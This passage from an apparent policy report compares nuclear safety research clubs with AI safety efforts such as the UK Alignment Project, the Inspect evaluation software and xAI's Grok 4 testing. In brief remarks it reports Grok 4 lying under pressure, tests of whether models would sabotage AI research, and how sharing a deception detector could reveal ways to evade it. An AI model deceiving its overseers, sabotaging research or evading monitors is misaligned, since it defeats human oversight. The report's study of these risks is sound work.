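The governing board can set the length of the confidential period. Otherwise, the period ends in October 2031, nine years after the agreement took effect, so a result from 2026 would stay confidential for about five years. Parties may publish earlier if the board approves.

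Such a delay gives countries a reason to pay for data they will later get for free. Suppose a set of results is worth €200,000 a year to Hungary for 15 years. Waiting nine years would cost it €1.8 million, so paying €668,600 is worthwhile. With a three-year delay, waiting would cost €600,000, and Hungary would do slightly better by staying out.

Nuclear fuel changes slowly enough that nine-year-old measurements are still useful. AI changes so fast that a safety test might be obsolete after two years, so even a much shorter delay in sharing it could last for most of its useful life. Such a delay would give countries a strong reason to join the club, but it would also leave everyone outside without the test when it mattered most.

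Under the agreement, the chair can send a warning to a party that stops paying. A party that does not settle its debt within sixty days loses its membership but normally keeps the results it has already received. If the parties cannot reach consensus, most decisions need the support of parties that contribute at least two-thirds of the funds. American and French organisations together pay 41%, so they could block such a decision but not impose one.

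### Accident software in return for work

The NRC writes computer programs, which engineers call codes, that simulate what happens when a reactor loses cooling or its fuel begins to melt. A regulator can use them to check a company's claim that a plant would survive a broken pipe. The NRC says foreign organisations can get the codes only if their country takes part in one of its programmes.

Members earn access to the codes at least partly through work. According to the NRC, members of the Code Applications and Maintenance Program (CAMP) get the latest versions, compare the codes' predictions with experiments or plant data, and report errors and possible improvements. At the spring 2019 meeting, members presented 19 technical reports. One, from Slovenia's Jožef Stefan Institute, examined how uncertain inputs affect a simulation of a plant that has lost all its electric power. Every participant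 must make contributions of this kind, and Slovenia owed one a year, according to the institute's own account (IJS, 2019).

Countries join for several years at a time. The Czech regulator, SÚJB, signed a five-year agreement in 2012 and later extended it by another five. In 1997 CAMP had 23 member countries. If each had made one contribution a year, as Slovenia did later, the NRC would have received 23 outside contributions to its software annually. Members therefore improved the code for everyone by using it, whereas most of the goods discussed so far merely lose nothing when another person uses them.

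A sister programme, the Cooperative Severe Accident Research Program, covers accidents in which the reactor core is damaged. The NRC has run it since 1988, and it had more than 25 member countries by 2015, according to the NRC's *Cooperative Severe Accident Research Program (CSARP)* (2015). Its main code, MELCOR, helped the NRC reconstruct the Fukushima accident. The Czech regulator's agreement for the programme (SÚJB, 2016) refers to a need to share equitably both the results and the effort of producing them.

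American officials also worried that foreign companies would use work funded by American taxpayers to compete with American firms, so the NRC barred CAMP members from using the codes commercially. But the agreements never defined commercial use, and the NRC (1997) feared that this vagueness would drive members away. Its staff proposed to spell out what members could do with the CAMP codes, and Travers (1999), in *Proposed Commercial Use of NRC-Developed Codes by Non-U.S. Organizations*, recommended similar clarifications for the severe-accident codes. An AI safety institute that restricted its tools to "non-commercial" users would face this problem immediately, because most of the models it wants people to test are commercial products.

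### The countries outside

These clubs limit free-riding fairly well, but they admit members based on money, skill and diplomatic standing, which can exclude the operators who create the risk by running reactors badly.

An organisation can join FIDES II only if the government of an NEA member country nominates it and every existing party agrees. Pakistan, Belarus and Iran operate power reactors but are not NEA members. CAMP may be easier to join, but a regulator with a few overworked engineers may be unable to run the codes, let alone write assessments of them.

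Leaving such a country out can cost its neighbours more than it saves them. Suppose the country's regulator could use an accident code to find a fault in a plant, and fixing the fault would cut the yearly chance of a severe accident from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 4,000. If an accident would cost the neighbours $20 billion, the fix would save them an expected $5 million a year. A few engineers' salaries would cost much less, so the neighbours should give the regulator the code and pay for people to run it.

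In the 1990s, after the Cold War, rich countries similarly paid for safety improvements at Soviet-designed reactors in eastern Europe, since fallout from an accident there could reach them. Such help makes sense for a weakest-link good.

Membership does not guarantee safety either. Japan was a partner in the NRC's severe-accident programme in the 1990s and had excellent nuclear engineers, but the operator of Fukushima had no defences against a tsunami as high as the one in 2011. A research programme can warn its members about a danger, but it usually cannot make them spend money on it. Regulators can, although some use that power poorly.

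### Rivals in the same club

Nuclear safety research programmes have admitted rivals as well as allies. In October 1990, before the Soviet Union collapsed, an American delegation led by an NRC official met Soviet nuclear scientists in Moscow to plan a joint programme, according to an NRC meeting record. Russia later joined the severe-accident programme, and an institute of its Academy of Sciences worked under an agreement with the NRC (1997) to develop and check models for the American codes.

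American and Chinese organisations still take part in a project that grew out of Halden's work on human error. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2026) listed 20 members in June 2026, including the NRC, the US Department of Energy and a reactor design institute in Shanghai. Each member's results can also go to approved organisations in its own country, including the Chinese state power company SPIC, Tokyo Electric and Rolls-Royce. The Halden fuel project also includes China but has suspended Russia.

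American and Chinese specialists have also met unofficially several times since 2018 to discuss nuclear security, the protection of nuclear material and plants from theft and sabotage. At their most recent meeting, in Beijing in July 2026, they discussed how AI models might help to test realistic threats, according to NTI, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear risks.

Evidence that civilian nuclear help encourages weapons programmes is a reason for caution about such contacts. *Spreading Temptation*, a statistical study of more than 2,000 agreements signed between 1950 and 2000, found this effect especially in countries facing security threats. But those agreements covered materials, technology and know-how of all kinds, so the study provides little evidence about the effects of sharing accident software or control-room research. It is a stronger reason to avoid giving a rival's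 engineers general nuclear training than to avoid sending them a safety report.

### Locks on nuclear weapons

A permissive action link is a lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code. In the early 1960s the United States began fitting these locks to its weapons in Europe because it feared that an ally's troops or a rogue officer might use the weapons. American officials also wanted the Soviet Union to have them, since an unauthorised Soviet launch could have started a war that neither government wanted.

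In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, Pentagon official John McNaughton gave a speech at an arms-control conference in Michigan explaining what the locks on American nuclear weapons did and why a nuclear power would want them. He explained this publicly partly so that Soviet officials would hear about it.

*Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, indicates that the United States gave the Soviet Union the idea of the locks and a general explanation, and that Soviet engineers had to work out how to put a lock in their own weapons. Bucknall and colleagues give a less detailed account, in which the United States shared "basic designs" for the locks, a phrase that suggests drawings an engineer could build from. They also write that the Americans could share at all because the early locks were simple, which fits Ding's account better than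 it fits the phrase "basic designs". The Soviet Union later installed locks, but it is hard to tell how much it owed to the American explanation.

The United States was less forthcoming later. In the 1990s it helped Russia extensively to guard nuclear weapons and materials but decided not to help China with the locks. After 2001 it paid for equipment and training to protect Pakistan's arsenal, but again did not include the locks. Ding asks why the United States helped in some of these cases and held back in others.

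Ding's explanation depends on how complex the technology is. An engineer can explain the principle behind a simple device in a few sentences without revealing much about their own country's weapons. As locks became more sophisticated, engineers built them deeper into the warhead. Explaining how to fit one then required tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people pick up by working together and can't easily write down. Engineers who pass it on may reveal how their own country's warheads work, and perhaps how to defeat its locks. Ding argues that states share complex safety technology with a rival only when their scientists have built enough trust to manage that danger.

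He tests this by comparing the four cases and tracing how the decisions came about. They differ roughly as follows.

| Recipient | Technology | Contact between scientists | American help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, early 1960s | Simple early locks | Little | An explanation of the principle |
| Russia, 1990s | Complex systems for guarding warheads and materials | Extensive | Joint work, equipment and training |
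| China, 1990s | Locks built into modern warheads | Brief, then cut off | No help with the locks |
| Pakistan, after 2001 | Locks built into modern warheads | Little | Equipment and training, but not the locks |

The United States explained the locks on its nuclear weapons to the Soviet Union but not to China, although it was closer to nuclear war with the Soviet Union in 1962 than with China in the 1990s. This counts against the idea that states share less with more dangerous enemies.

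The comparison between Russia and China is the most useful for Ding's argument about trust, because both cases come from the same decade. American and Soviet weapons scientists had already worked together on the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which each side measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. Many kept in touch after the Soviet Union collapsed. Exchanges with Chinese laboratories began only in the mid-1990s and ended a few years later, when a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead secrets.

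Other differences could also explain the result. Russia had thousands of weapons, unpaid guards and a collapsing economy, so Americans had a much stronger reason to help and Russia had a stronger reason to accept. China had far fewer weapons and kept them under tight control. The Non-Proliferation Treaty bars the United States from helping states outside the five recognised nuclear powers, such as Pakistan, to acquire nuclear weapons, and lawyers disagreed about whether safety devices counted as such help. Pakistani officers also feared that American locks would contain a hidden way to disable their weapons. Bucknall and colleagues raise a similar concern about backdoors in jointly built software.

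There are only four cases and at least as many plausible causes, so nobody can say how much of the difference was due to the complexity of the technology. Trust is also hard to separate from cooperation, because cooperation produces some of the trust that is supposed to make it possible. Ding's theory seems to explain the downsides of sharing for the giver more reliably than it predicts when governments will share.

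### Sharing a principle or sharing a method in AI

Some AI safety results resemble the early locks. A researcher can explain in a minute why developers should keep some test questions secret, or why a second model should check an AI agent's actions before they take effect. A rival can then build its own version while learning almost nothing about the sharing country's systems.

Other methods work only with close help from the people who developed them. Suppose a team has trained a detector to recognise signs of deception in one model's internal activity. To make it work on a rival's model, the team's engineers might have to explain how they chose their training examples, which signals misled them and what kinds of deception the detector still misses. Those answers could reveal how the first model works and how to evade its detector. The rival would also have to give foreign engineers access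 to its own model, which it may be even less willing to do.

Software lies somewhere in between. A regulator that receives the NRC's accident codes gets a working tool that contains many lessons its developers learned over decades, whereas McNaughton's speech did not give anyone a working lock. Users may still want help, and American companies can pay the NRC $5,000 a year for technical support and updates to its main accident codes, or $1,000 once for a lower level of support. A government that shares AI safety software can likewise decide separately whether to release the program and whether to offer help from the people who understand it.

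The government could find out how much a method depends on the people who developed it by giving the paper and code to a team that has never spoken to them. If the team gets the method to work, developers abroad probably can too, including a rival's. If the team fails, publishing would give a rival little immediate help but would also do little for safety abroad. The government would then have to decide which countries' engineers it trusted enough to teach.

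## The Alignment Project, a British fund for researchers in many countries

In July 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute opened the Alignment Project, which collects money from governments, companies and charities and gives it to researchers in any country. They work on alignment, the part of AI safety research that tries to make AI systems act as people intend and stay under human control. Nobody has to contribute to the fund to read what they publish, whereas the nuclear research clubs charge their members and make outsiders wait for results.

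### What the fund pays for

Grants in the first round ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*. Researchers can also get cloud computing credits and regular advice from the institute's scientists. Private investors may put money into start-ups in return for shares.

The fund offers more help than a published paper does, but it does not teach basic skills. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) excludes training costs because teams should already have the skills they need. The fund therefore mostly helps people who already have some absorptive capacity.

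The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes a range of projects. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying the theory of incentives to AI, including cases where designers deliberately make a system forget, which an employer cannot do with a human.

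The third project, at Stanford, concerns optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's internal numbers during training. Today's optimisers produce strong models, but nobody can reliably predict which of many possible solutions they will reach. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing an optimiser whose behaviour should follow a known probability distribution, which might let developers steer training away from misaligned solutions. They will also test whether a related change makes training faster and improves performance. If it does, this will be a clear case of entanglement, because the fund will have paid for a capability advance that any developer can copy.

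### Where the money came from

The fund opened with a little over £15 million. In February 2026, the institute announced another £12 million, which brought the total to £27 million. OpenAI gave $7.5 million (about £5.6 million) of the new money. The institute did not say how much each of the other new backers gave.

| Kind of support | Backers | Amount in the announcements |
|---|---|---|
| British public money | AI Security Institute; UK Research and Innovation, the main public research funder; ARIA, an agency for ambitious research | Not given |
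| Other governments' money | Canadian AI Safety Institute, with the research organisation CIFAR; Australian AI Safety Institute | Not given |
| Foundations and investors | Schmidt Sciences, Renaissance Philanthropy, Halcyon Futures, AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Safe AI Fund, Sympatico Ventures | Not given |
| Company cash | OpenAI | £5.6 million |
| Company computing credits | Amazon Web Services | Up to £5 million |
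| Company support of unstated form | Anthropic, Microsoft | Not given |

The Amazon figure comes from the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, which does not make clear whether the credits are part of the £15 million. If they are, OpenAI and Amazon together supply up to 39% of the fund, and everyone else supplies at least £16.4 million. British taxpayers cannot work out their share from these figures. The credits probably cost Amazon less than their face value, since it may have machines that would otherwise be idle.

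### One round, and no second in 2026

The institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or roughly one application in 13. The winners work in only eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. A fund open to everyone can still end up paying people in a few places, because the experienced teams are there.

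The average award was about £450,000 if the whole £27 million went to these projects, which is not certain. The institute has described the sum both as money available and as money awarded, and the AI minister told Parliament that the fund was distributing "up to" that amount (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*).

In February 2026, the institute promised a second round that summer. By August, it had written on the fund's website that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to offer other academic grants. It gave no reason there. The 41 shortlisted teams that did not get funding had already spent weeks improving their proposals with the institute's scientists, and some of that work will be wasted if no similar round follows.

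Many of the grants are also short. The institute recommended four to six months for projects it funded directly and six to 24 months for the fund in general. Arrow thought governments were needed most for basic research, which can take years, but the government's own money comes with the shortest recommended timetable. The annual budget may be part of the reason, since recipients must return unspent money at the end of the financial year if the government asks for it.

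### Who may apply

Researchers of any nationality could apply from universities, non-profits and companies anywhere in the world. Independent researchers could also apply, and the institute might find an organisation to manage their grant. The published rules did not exclude any country by name, but all applicants had to pass checks on their finances, legal registration and risk of fraud.

Some conditions favour established institutions. The fund normally pays each month for work already done, so a team needs enough cash to cover salaries in the meantime. A university can usually manage this more easily than a small non-profit in a poor country. Either side can also end a grant from the British government with 30 working days' notice, which makes it harder to hire someone for two years.

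### Who owns the results and who may read them

DSIT, the science department that funded the institute when the fund opened, has published its standard grant agreement. The published copy still has an official's drafting query in the margin, so signed agreements may differ in places. Under the agreement, researchers own what they produce with the grant. The government gets a permanent, free, worldwide licence to use the results "for the purpose of supporting other projects", including by publishing them and passing them on to others.

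A university team could use a grant to build a tool that detects deception in AI models, then move the tool into a new company. A frontier developer could then buy the company and stop offering the tool to competitors. The government could still license the tool to another project, because the sale would not cancel the government's licence. But that licence does not cover software the team wrote before the grant, and the tool may not work without that software. Other developers would also have to wait for the government to act, since they receive no rights of their own.

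Unlike NIH's policy, the agreement doesn't require researchers to publish or set a deadline for doing so. It only allows them to spend grant money on publishing. A project's milestones might include a paper, and applicants had to explain how they would share their findings, but a plan in an application is weaker than a general rule. When someone asked how the fund would make results accessible to the public, the written answer included the sentence "No specific operational measures to ensure accessibility were given."

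Most academics will publish anyway, because their careers depend on it. The gap matters more for code and for methods that failed, which researchers often have little reason to write up. Every team must send the institute a final report, and the government's licence seems broad enough to let the institute publish it. Publishing these reports would take little effort and save other teams from repeating failed experiments.

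The rules on secrecy are vague, and the agreement has no specific procedure for a dangerous result, such as a reliable way to make a model ignore its safeguards. Researchers must obey export-control law and may not disclose the government's confidential information. Since they own their results, they seem free to publish them, but ownership could be less clear if one of the institute's scientists helped develop a method. The institute told applicants that funders would decide on any limits to publication case by case.

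These terms apply only to grants from the British government. The UK AI Security Institute's *How to apply* says that other funders may use different terms, but it links only to the DSIT agreement, so the terms that a company or foundation attaches to its grants are not public there. Start-ups that take venture capital may have to keep their results private because investors expect to make money from them, so this part of the Alignment Project could produce ordinary private goods.

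### Why Britain pays researchers abroad

In the earlier example of unequal countries, the middle-sized country contributed nothing because the large one was already paying. Britain has fewer frontier developers than the United States but still started the fund, so it must expect some return.

Part of that return is protection, because the most capable models in use in Britain come mainly from American companies. A researcher in California who makes one of them safer protects people in Leeds as much as a researcher in Leeds would. Suppose Britain's public contribution is £10 million and a serious AI accident would cost the country £20 billion. The grants would pay for themselves if they lowered the chance of that accident by 1 in 2,000. Nobody can measure so small a change, but the example shows that the spending could be sensible even if much of the money goes abroad.

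Another reason to fund researchers abroad is that few people can do this work. A fund for British residents alone could not have paid Bergemann, Morris or Silverstein at their American universities. The Alignment Project also tries to recruit people who have never worked on AI safety, which is easier to do across 42 countries than in one, and its projects include work in mathematics, economics and cognitive science.

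Britain also gains influence over what researchers study. The institute chose the fund's priorities and assigned a scientist to help each shortlisted team refine its proposal. After the award, researchers typically have a monthly call with the institute, so its staff hear about methods, including failed ones, before anyone publishes them. As Cohen and Levinthal argued about companies, taking part in research makes it easier to use other people's results. This ability may be the most valuable thing Britain keeps for itself.

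Ministers have talked more about reputation and growth. When the fund opened, the UK government argued that solving alignment would make people trust AI and so "maintain Britain's competitive edge". The edge is doubtful, because if the results are free, they will make AI more trustworthy in France and Japan too. Britain will have an edge only if its companies adopt them faster.

British taxpayers also have a reasonable complaint. Norway paid a large share of the Halden reactor project and kept the staff and the expertise, but when Britain pays a professor at Stanford, much of the local benefit, such as trained students, stays in California. The American government might also have funded the same work, in which case Britain has mostly saved it money. The UK AI Security Institute tries to avoid this in its smaller Challenge Fund by asking for research that would not otherwise happen, according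 to the institute's *Grants*. The Alignment Project's five selection criteria (relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use and a capable team) include no such test.

Canada funds safety research at home and through the British fund. It set up an AI safety institute in 2024 with C$50 million over five years. Under that programme, CIFAR runs grants for researchers and the National Research Council carries out projects that the government chooses. Paying into the British fund gives Canada a say in a larger programme without having to run another competition. CIFAR also advertised the British call to researchers, so some of Canada's contribution could come back as grants. LawZero, in Montreal, may be an example, but the announcements do not show who paid for its project.

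### Are the companies paying enough?

OpenAI's $7.5 million is a large part of this fund but probably small beside what OpenAI stands to gain. Suppose a company expects to earn $10 billion from AI agents, but only if customers can trust them. Research that raised its chance of success by 0.075 percentage points would be worth $7.5 million to it. A company with that much at stake should be willing to give a good deal more, unless it thinks outside research is nearly useless or that it can spend the money better itself. The same reasoning applies to Microsoft and Amazon, which are among the most valuable companies in the world. The journalist Tom Quinn questioned whether safety investment of this size could keep pace with the industry's growth.

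A fair test of free-riding must also count a company's own safety research. OpenAI writes in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that it invests heavily in such research and that the grant supports a different kind of work. Its staff study problems that require its most advanced models and a lot of computing power, while outsiders can explore theories that do not fit any company's plans and may matter if today's methods stop working. OpenAI's explanation is plausible because this is the exploratory research that Trout expected companies to neglect.

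OpenAI's announcement doesn't include a figure for its internal safety budget, so outsiders can't tell from it whether the grant replaced some of that spending. An academic team usually costs much less than a team of company researchers, which gives a company a reason to move theoretical work outside. But even complete replacement might help other developers. If OpenAI cut £5.6 million of research that it would have kept secret and gave the money to professors who publish, total spending would stay the same but more of the research would be public.

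There is better evidence that the grant added to the fund itself. OpenAI writes that the grant increased the number of already reviewed projects that the institute could support. At the average award, £5.6 million would pay for about 12 projects. The institute had shortlisted more proposals than it funded, so good proposals still needed funding.

Google, Meta and xAI do not appear on the UK AI Security Institute's list of backers, but they can use anything the researchers publish. Google DeepMind does contribute through its own safety research and through one of its scientists, who advises the fund. But the fund cannot make any developer contribute, because it cannot withhold published papers from those that don't.

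### Company money and the choice of research

Apart from the amount, the best reason to accept company money is that these companies have to apply the results. A developer that has followed a project for a year is more likely to try its method than one that first sees it in a journal. Companies could instead run a fund themselves. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes awards of more than $5 million to 11 teams in its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. A government-led fund gives researchers more independence from the companies, at least if the government controls which projects are funded.

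That control is incomplete in the Alignment Project. A panel assesses the full applications, and the scientists who helped to write them cannot sit on it. But each funder may also review and score applications by its own criteria, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*. A company among the funders could therefore decline to pay for a project that might embarrass it. Other funders could pay for it instead, which is an advantage of having many, but their budgets are also limited.

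OpenAI writes that its grant does not influence the selection process. The timing partly supports this. Applications closed in September 2025, five months before OpenAI announced its grant, so few applicants could have shaped their proposals to please it. But Anthropic and Amazon were backers from the start, and applicants to any future round would know about OpenAI too. Researchers who hope for another grant, or a job, may avoid awkward subjects without anyone asking them to.

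The fund's priorities also suit companies fairly well. Both of its main questions are about how to make AI systems behave safely, not whether anyone should build a particular system at all. The institute set those questions before OpenAI and Microsoft joined, so they are poor evidence that either company influenced the fund. Still, they mean company money supports work that most developers would welcome.

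Companies that review applications could also get an early look at unpublished ideas. British MPs have raised a similar concern about ARIA, one of the fund's public backers. ARIA's chair, Matt Clifford, took a role at Anthropic and intended to stay on at ARIA. In the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, called this "a clear conflict of interest" and asked how the government would protect commercially valuable information. Her letter does not mention the Alignment Project, which ARIA and Anthropic both support.

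The institute promised to consider conflicts of interest from the first review. It could also publish which funder paid for each project and any conditions on publication. It could require companies to put their money into a common pool and let the panel alone choose the projects. Some companies might then give less, as CGIAR's donors might if they could not earmark their money. But a company that wants only independent research, as OpenAI says it does, would lose nothing by agreeing.

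## Inspect and the ability to use free safety tools

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which runs the Alignment Project, also releases Inspect, the software it uses to test AI models, for free. Anyone can download it without a grant or a partner government. If free release were enough to spread the benefits of safety research, the effect should be visible with Inspect, because it is a working tool rather than a description of one.

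The institute released Inspect on 10 May 2024. The UK government's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* (2024) called it the first safety-testing platform led by a state-backed body to be released for wider use. The MIT licence lets anyone use, change or sell the software if they keep the copyright notice. A company can therefore test a commercial product with Inspect without having to work out what "non-commercial" means, as users of the American nuclear codes had to.

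### From a question to a score

A test in Inspect has a dataset of questions, a solver that gets an answer from the model, and a scorer that marks it. UK AISI's online documentation, *Inspect*, includes a small example test of cybersecurity advice. One question in its dataset is how to store passwords securely. The reference answer recommends strong hashing with salt, which means scrambling each password together with random text so that a thief who copies the database cannot easily recover the passwords.

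The solver sends the model the question with an instruction to answer briefly, as a security expert would. If the model replies, "Use bcrypt with a different salt for each user," it is right, but a program that looked for the exact words of the reference answer would mark it wrong. The scorer therefore has an AI model judge whether the two answers agree. Inspect repeats this for every question, and the model's score is the fraction it gets right, so 80 out of 100 is 0.80. Inspect also saves a readable log of each answer and its mark.

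By default, the model under test marks its own answers. The user can choose another model as the marker, and probably should.

Other tests give the model a task to carry out. In a hacking test, the model gets a sandbox, an isolated computer where it can run commands without damaging anything outside. It has to find a hidden piece of text, and the scorer checks whether its answer contains that text. The documentation's example allows three attempts and 30 messages. A user can run the same test on another company's model by changing one term in the command.

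### Who keeps the software working

JJ Allaire, founder of the software company RStudio, developed Inspect during a sabbatical at the institute (Husain, 2025, *Inspect AI, An OSS Python Library For LLM Evals*). He later founded Meridian Labs, a non-profit that now develops Inspect with the institute. They still update it often, and UK AISI's *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026) came out on 26 September 2026.

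More than 240 people have contributed code to the main program, according to UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*. They include staff of METR, an American non-profit that measures what AI models can do. Others write add-ons. One independent programmer asked for 10,000 in donations to pay for his next month of work, according to Manifund's *1 month full time contributing software to Inspect*. Meridian later built on his sandbox code.

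Most users also want ready-made tests. Allaire's *Announcing Inspect Evals* introduced a free collection of these, which the institute created with Arcadia Impact, a London organisation, and Canada's Vector Institute. The collection has grown from dozens of tests to more than 200. In *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*, Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025) explain that volunteers do much of the work in five-week groups, each with a project manager and five to ten engineers. They convert a published test to run in Inspect, then check that a model's score comes within 5% of the published result. It often doesn't, because researchers leave out details such as the exact settings of the model they tested.

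The institute pays Arcadia to maintain the collection. In 2025, Arcadia asked for funding for three full-time-equivalent staff, but a £53,000 contract for September to November covered only 1.2. In *Inspect Evals*, an appeal for $50,000, Arcadia Impact warned that this left it with about two-thirds of the engineering time it needed to answer most bug reports within three days. Private donors supplied the $50,000.

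This is a small sum for software that both the British and American governments' testers use. Those testers told Arcadia that they did not fully trust the tests and had to check them themselves. If ten organisations each spend three days checking the same test, they spend 30 days on work that Arcadia could do once in three days, but each would rather someone else paid Arcadia. Maintenance is also harder to announce than new research. The Alignment Project's £27 million is about 500 times the value of that contract.

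### Downloads, users and decisions

pepy.tech's *inspect-ai* lists more than 115 million downloads of Inspect, including about 3.7 million in a recent 30-day period. Those figures include automated downloads. A team's servers may download a new copy every time an engineer changes the code, and about 1,200 teams doing so 100 times a day would account for the whole monthly figure. The count is therefore a poor measure of how many people use Inspect, and it doesn't show what they use it for.

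Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, replaced its own software with Inspect after a three-month trial. *Apollo is adopting Inspect* explains that the organisation expected to get features that would take months to build. METR runs its tests on a platform it built on top of Inspect. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation based its version of Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, on the one in the free collection, according to a UK AISI staff member. UK AISI says other governments have adopted Inspect but does not name them.

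xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, used Inspect to run Cybench on its Grok 4 model. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) reports a 43% success rate. xAI then decided that training and instructing Grok to refuse harmful requests was enough protection against hacking, because models were still much weaker than human professionals at carrying out a complete attack. xAI also had results from outside testers, so the Inspect score was at most part of the reason it decided against further safeguards.

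None of these accounts describes a developer delaying or changing a model because of an Inspect score. That may have happened in private, since companies have little reason to publicise a failed test. Silicon Republic's *UK releases open-source platform to boost AI safety testing* reported that when Inspect came out, Amanda Brock of the non-profit OpenUK proposed judging it by how many of the companies that had promised to have their models tested did so. Her measure is better than downloads, though a company can have its model tested and ignore the result.

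### What three users would need

UK AISI acknowledges that, besides the code, testers need somewhere safe to run untrusted code, computers to host models, and a way to control what they spend on API calls to AI companies. In June 2026, the institute published a guide to building all this, including the code it could release. The guide saves engineers time, but a research group still has to employ engineers to use it.

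Users differ a good deal in what they already have.

| Need | Frontier developer | Small company adapting an open model | Institute with little computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Has every version, including those without safeguards | Downloads the files | Pays to use public versions, or downloads open models |
| Computing time | Uses its own or rented data centres | Rents chips for each test | Can afford short tests but may be unable to host the largest open models |
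| Engineers | Has whole teams | Can spare part of one person's time | Has to compete with companies for a few |
| Questions | Can pay translators | Needs some about its own product | Needs some in local languages |

Nobody has published a full set of costs for these users, but Arcadia's figures allow a rough estimate. Its £90,000 budget, including the donations, would have paid for about three people for three months, or £10,000 per person per month. Volunteers who cannot afford to run a whole test run a random part of it, either spending up to $100 or using 10% to 20% of the questions. If $100 pays for that share, the whole test costs $500 to $1,000. Long tasks in a sandbox can cost much more.

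Such sums are trivial for a frontier developer, which can also test its own model without safeguards. xAI removed Grok 4's safeguards before testing whether the model could help with weapons or hacking. An outsider who pays for the public version may learn only that a filter blocked the question.

Suppose a small company adapts an open model for insurance firms and releases four versions a year. It cannot rely on the original developer's test results, because its own changes may have weakened the model's refusals. Running ten tests on each version, at $500 of computing per test, would cost $20,000 a year, or about £15,000. An engineer who spent a quarter of the year on the tests would cost £30,000, twice as much as the computing.

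Running only part of a test saves money but can hide that kind of damage. Suppose a test has 500 harmful requests and the company uses 100 of them. The original model refuses 95 and the adapted one refuses 91. Abbas and colleagues give the 95% margin of error for such a difference as

1.96 × √(SE₁² + SE₂²),

where each SE is the standard error of one model's score. Here the margin is about 7 percentage points, so a fall of 4 could easily be chance. If the rates were the same on all 500 requests, the margin would be about 3 points and the company could be fairly sure that its changes had made the model less safe. Comparing the two models request by request usually narrows the margin further.

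A government institute could afford the same tests. Ten tests on each of five leading models would cost $25,000 to $50,000, and the models would run on the AI companies' own computers. A lack of computing power therefore matters less for this work than for studying the largest open models, work that UK AISI associates with supercomputers.

Language is often a bigger problem. Kenya was a founding member of the international network of AI safety institutes, according to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*. Kenyan testers would want to know how models behave in Swahili. xAI translated its harmful requests into Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, Arabic and Russian. RealityTest, which UK AISI released in June 2026 to check whether AI systems admit to being AI, covers five languages. At $10 to translate and check each request, a Swahili set of 500 would cost $5,000. The testers would also need Swahili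 speakers to check the marks given by a model, since a model that writes poor Swahili may also mark it badly.

### Who publishes safety research and who applies it

There are few data on who produces safety research. Bucknall and colleagues report that most American safety research has no foreign co-authors, and that among the papers that do, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most common source. They leave out 2023 and 2024 because the figures are incomplete, so their count ends before any AI safety institute had opened. The count also covers only co-authorship, so it misses, for example, an engineer in Brazil who applies an American method without publishing anything.

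Leading developers publish some of their safety work. Anthropic, for example, released Petri, a free tool in which one AI model questions another and a third scores the conversation for signs of deception or similar behaviour. Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. The British institute, which released Inspect for free, uses Petri to study whether models would sabotage AI research. Anthropic has since handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs so that other companies will trust the results more.

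Developers also withhold a good deal of information. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026) argues that the documents companies release with their models have become part of public accountability for those models, even though the most important evidence behind a release may remain unpublished. Secrecy is sometimes sensible, as when developers keep test questions private.

The clearest evidence that a company trailing the leaders applied other people's safety research also comes from xAI, which was founded in 2023, years after OpenAI and Anthropic. xAI evaluated Grok 4 with nine tests that others had developed, including one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, and two of its own. In a test of practical virology, human experts scored 22% and Grok 4 scored at least 60%. xAI writes that it added filters against biological weapons because of the model's strong abilities in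 biology. In another test, Grok 4 lied under pressure in 43% of cases, even after xAI had lowered the rate by telling it to be honest. Outside research seems to have affected what xAI released in these cases, although the company might have added the filters anyway.

xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) likewise cites standards from NIST, the American standards agency, and practices from the Frontier Model Forum. Critics doubt that this makes much difference. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong about an earlier version, complained that the framework did very little to reduce risk. In the discussion below it, one participant argued that lying under pressure has almost nothing to do with the danger of a misaligned AI. If so, xAI measured something easy to measure and learned little about the risk that mattered.

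A company that uses free tests has no duty to keep reporting the results. xAI organised its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) around malicious use and loss of control. But the company, by then trading as SpaceXAI, wrote in the later Grok 4.5 card that the document's main purpose was to describe the model's capabilities.

### Does free release help those who are behind?

Supporters of free release say it helps laggards catch up on safety, while sceptics say it mainly helps organisations that were already capable. xAI fits both descriptions, because it was late to publish safety results but had plenty of money, chips and engineers. METR, Apollo and the American government's testers were skilled before they adopted Inspect.

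That list supports the sceptics, but it is probably biased, because organisations with many engineers are also the ones that write about their software. A small company may run one free test, fix a problem and never mention it. None of the named users is a small company adapting an open model or an institute in a poor country, but such users may be either rare or unreported.

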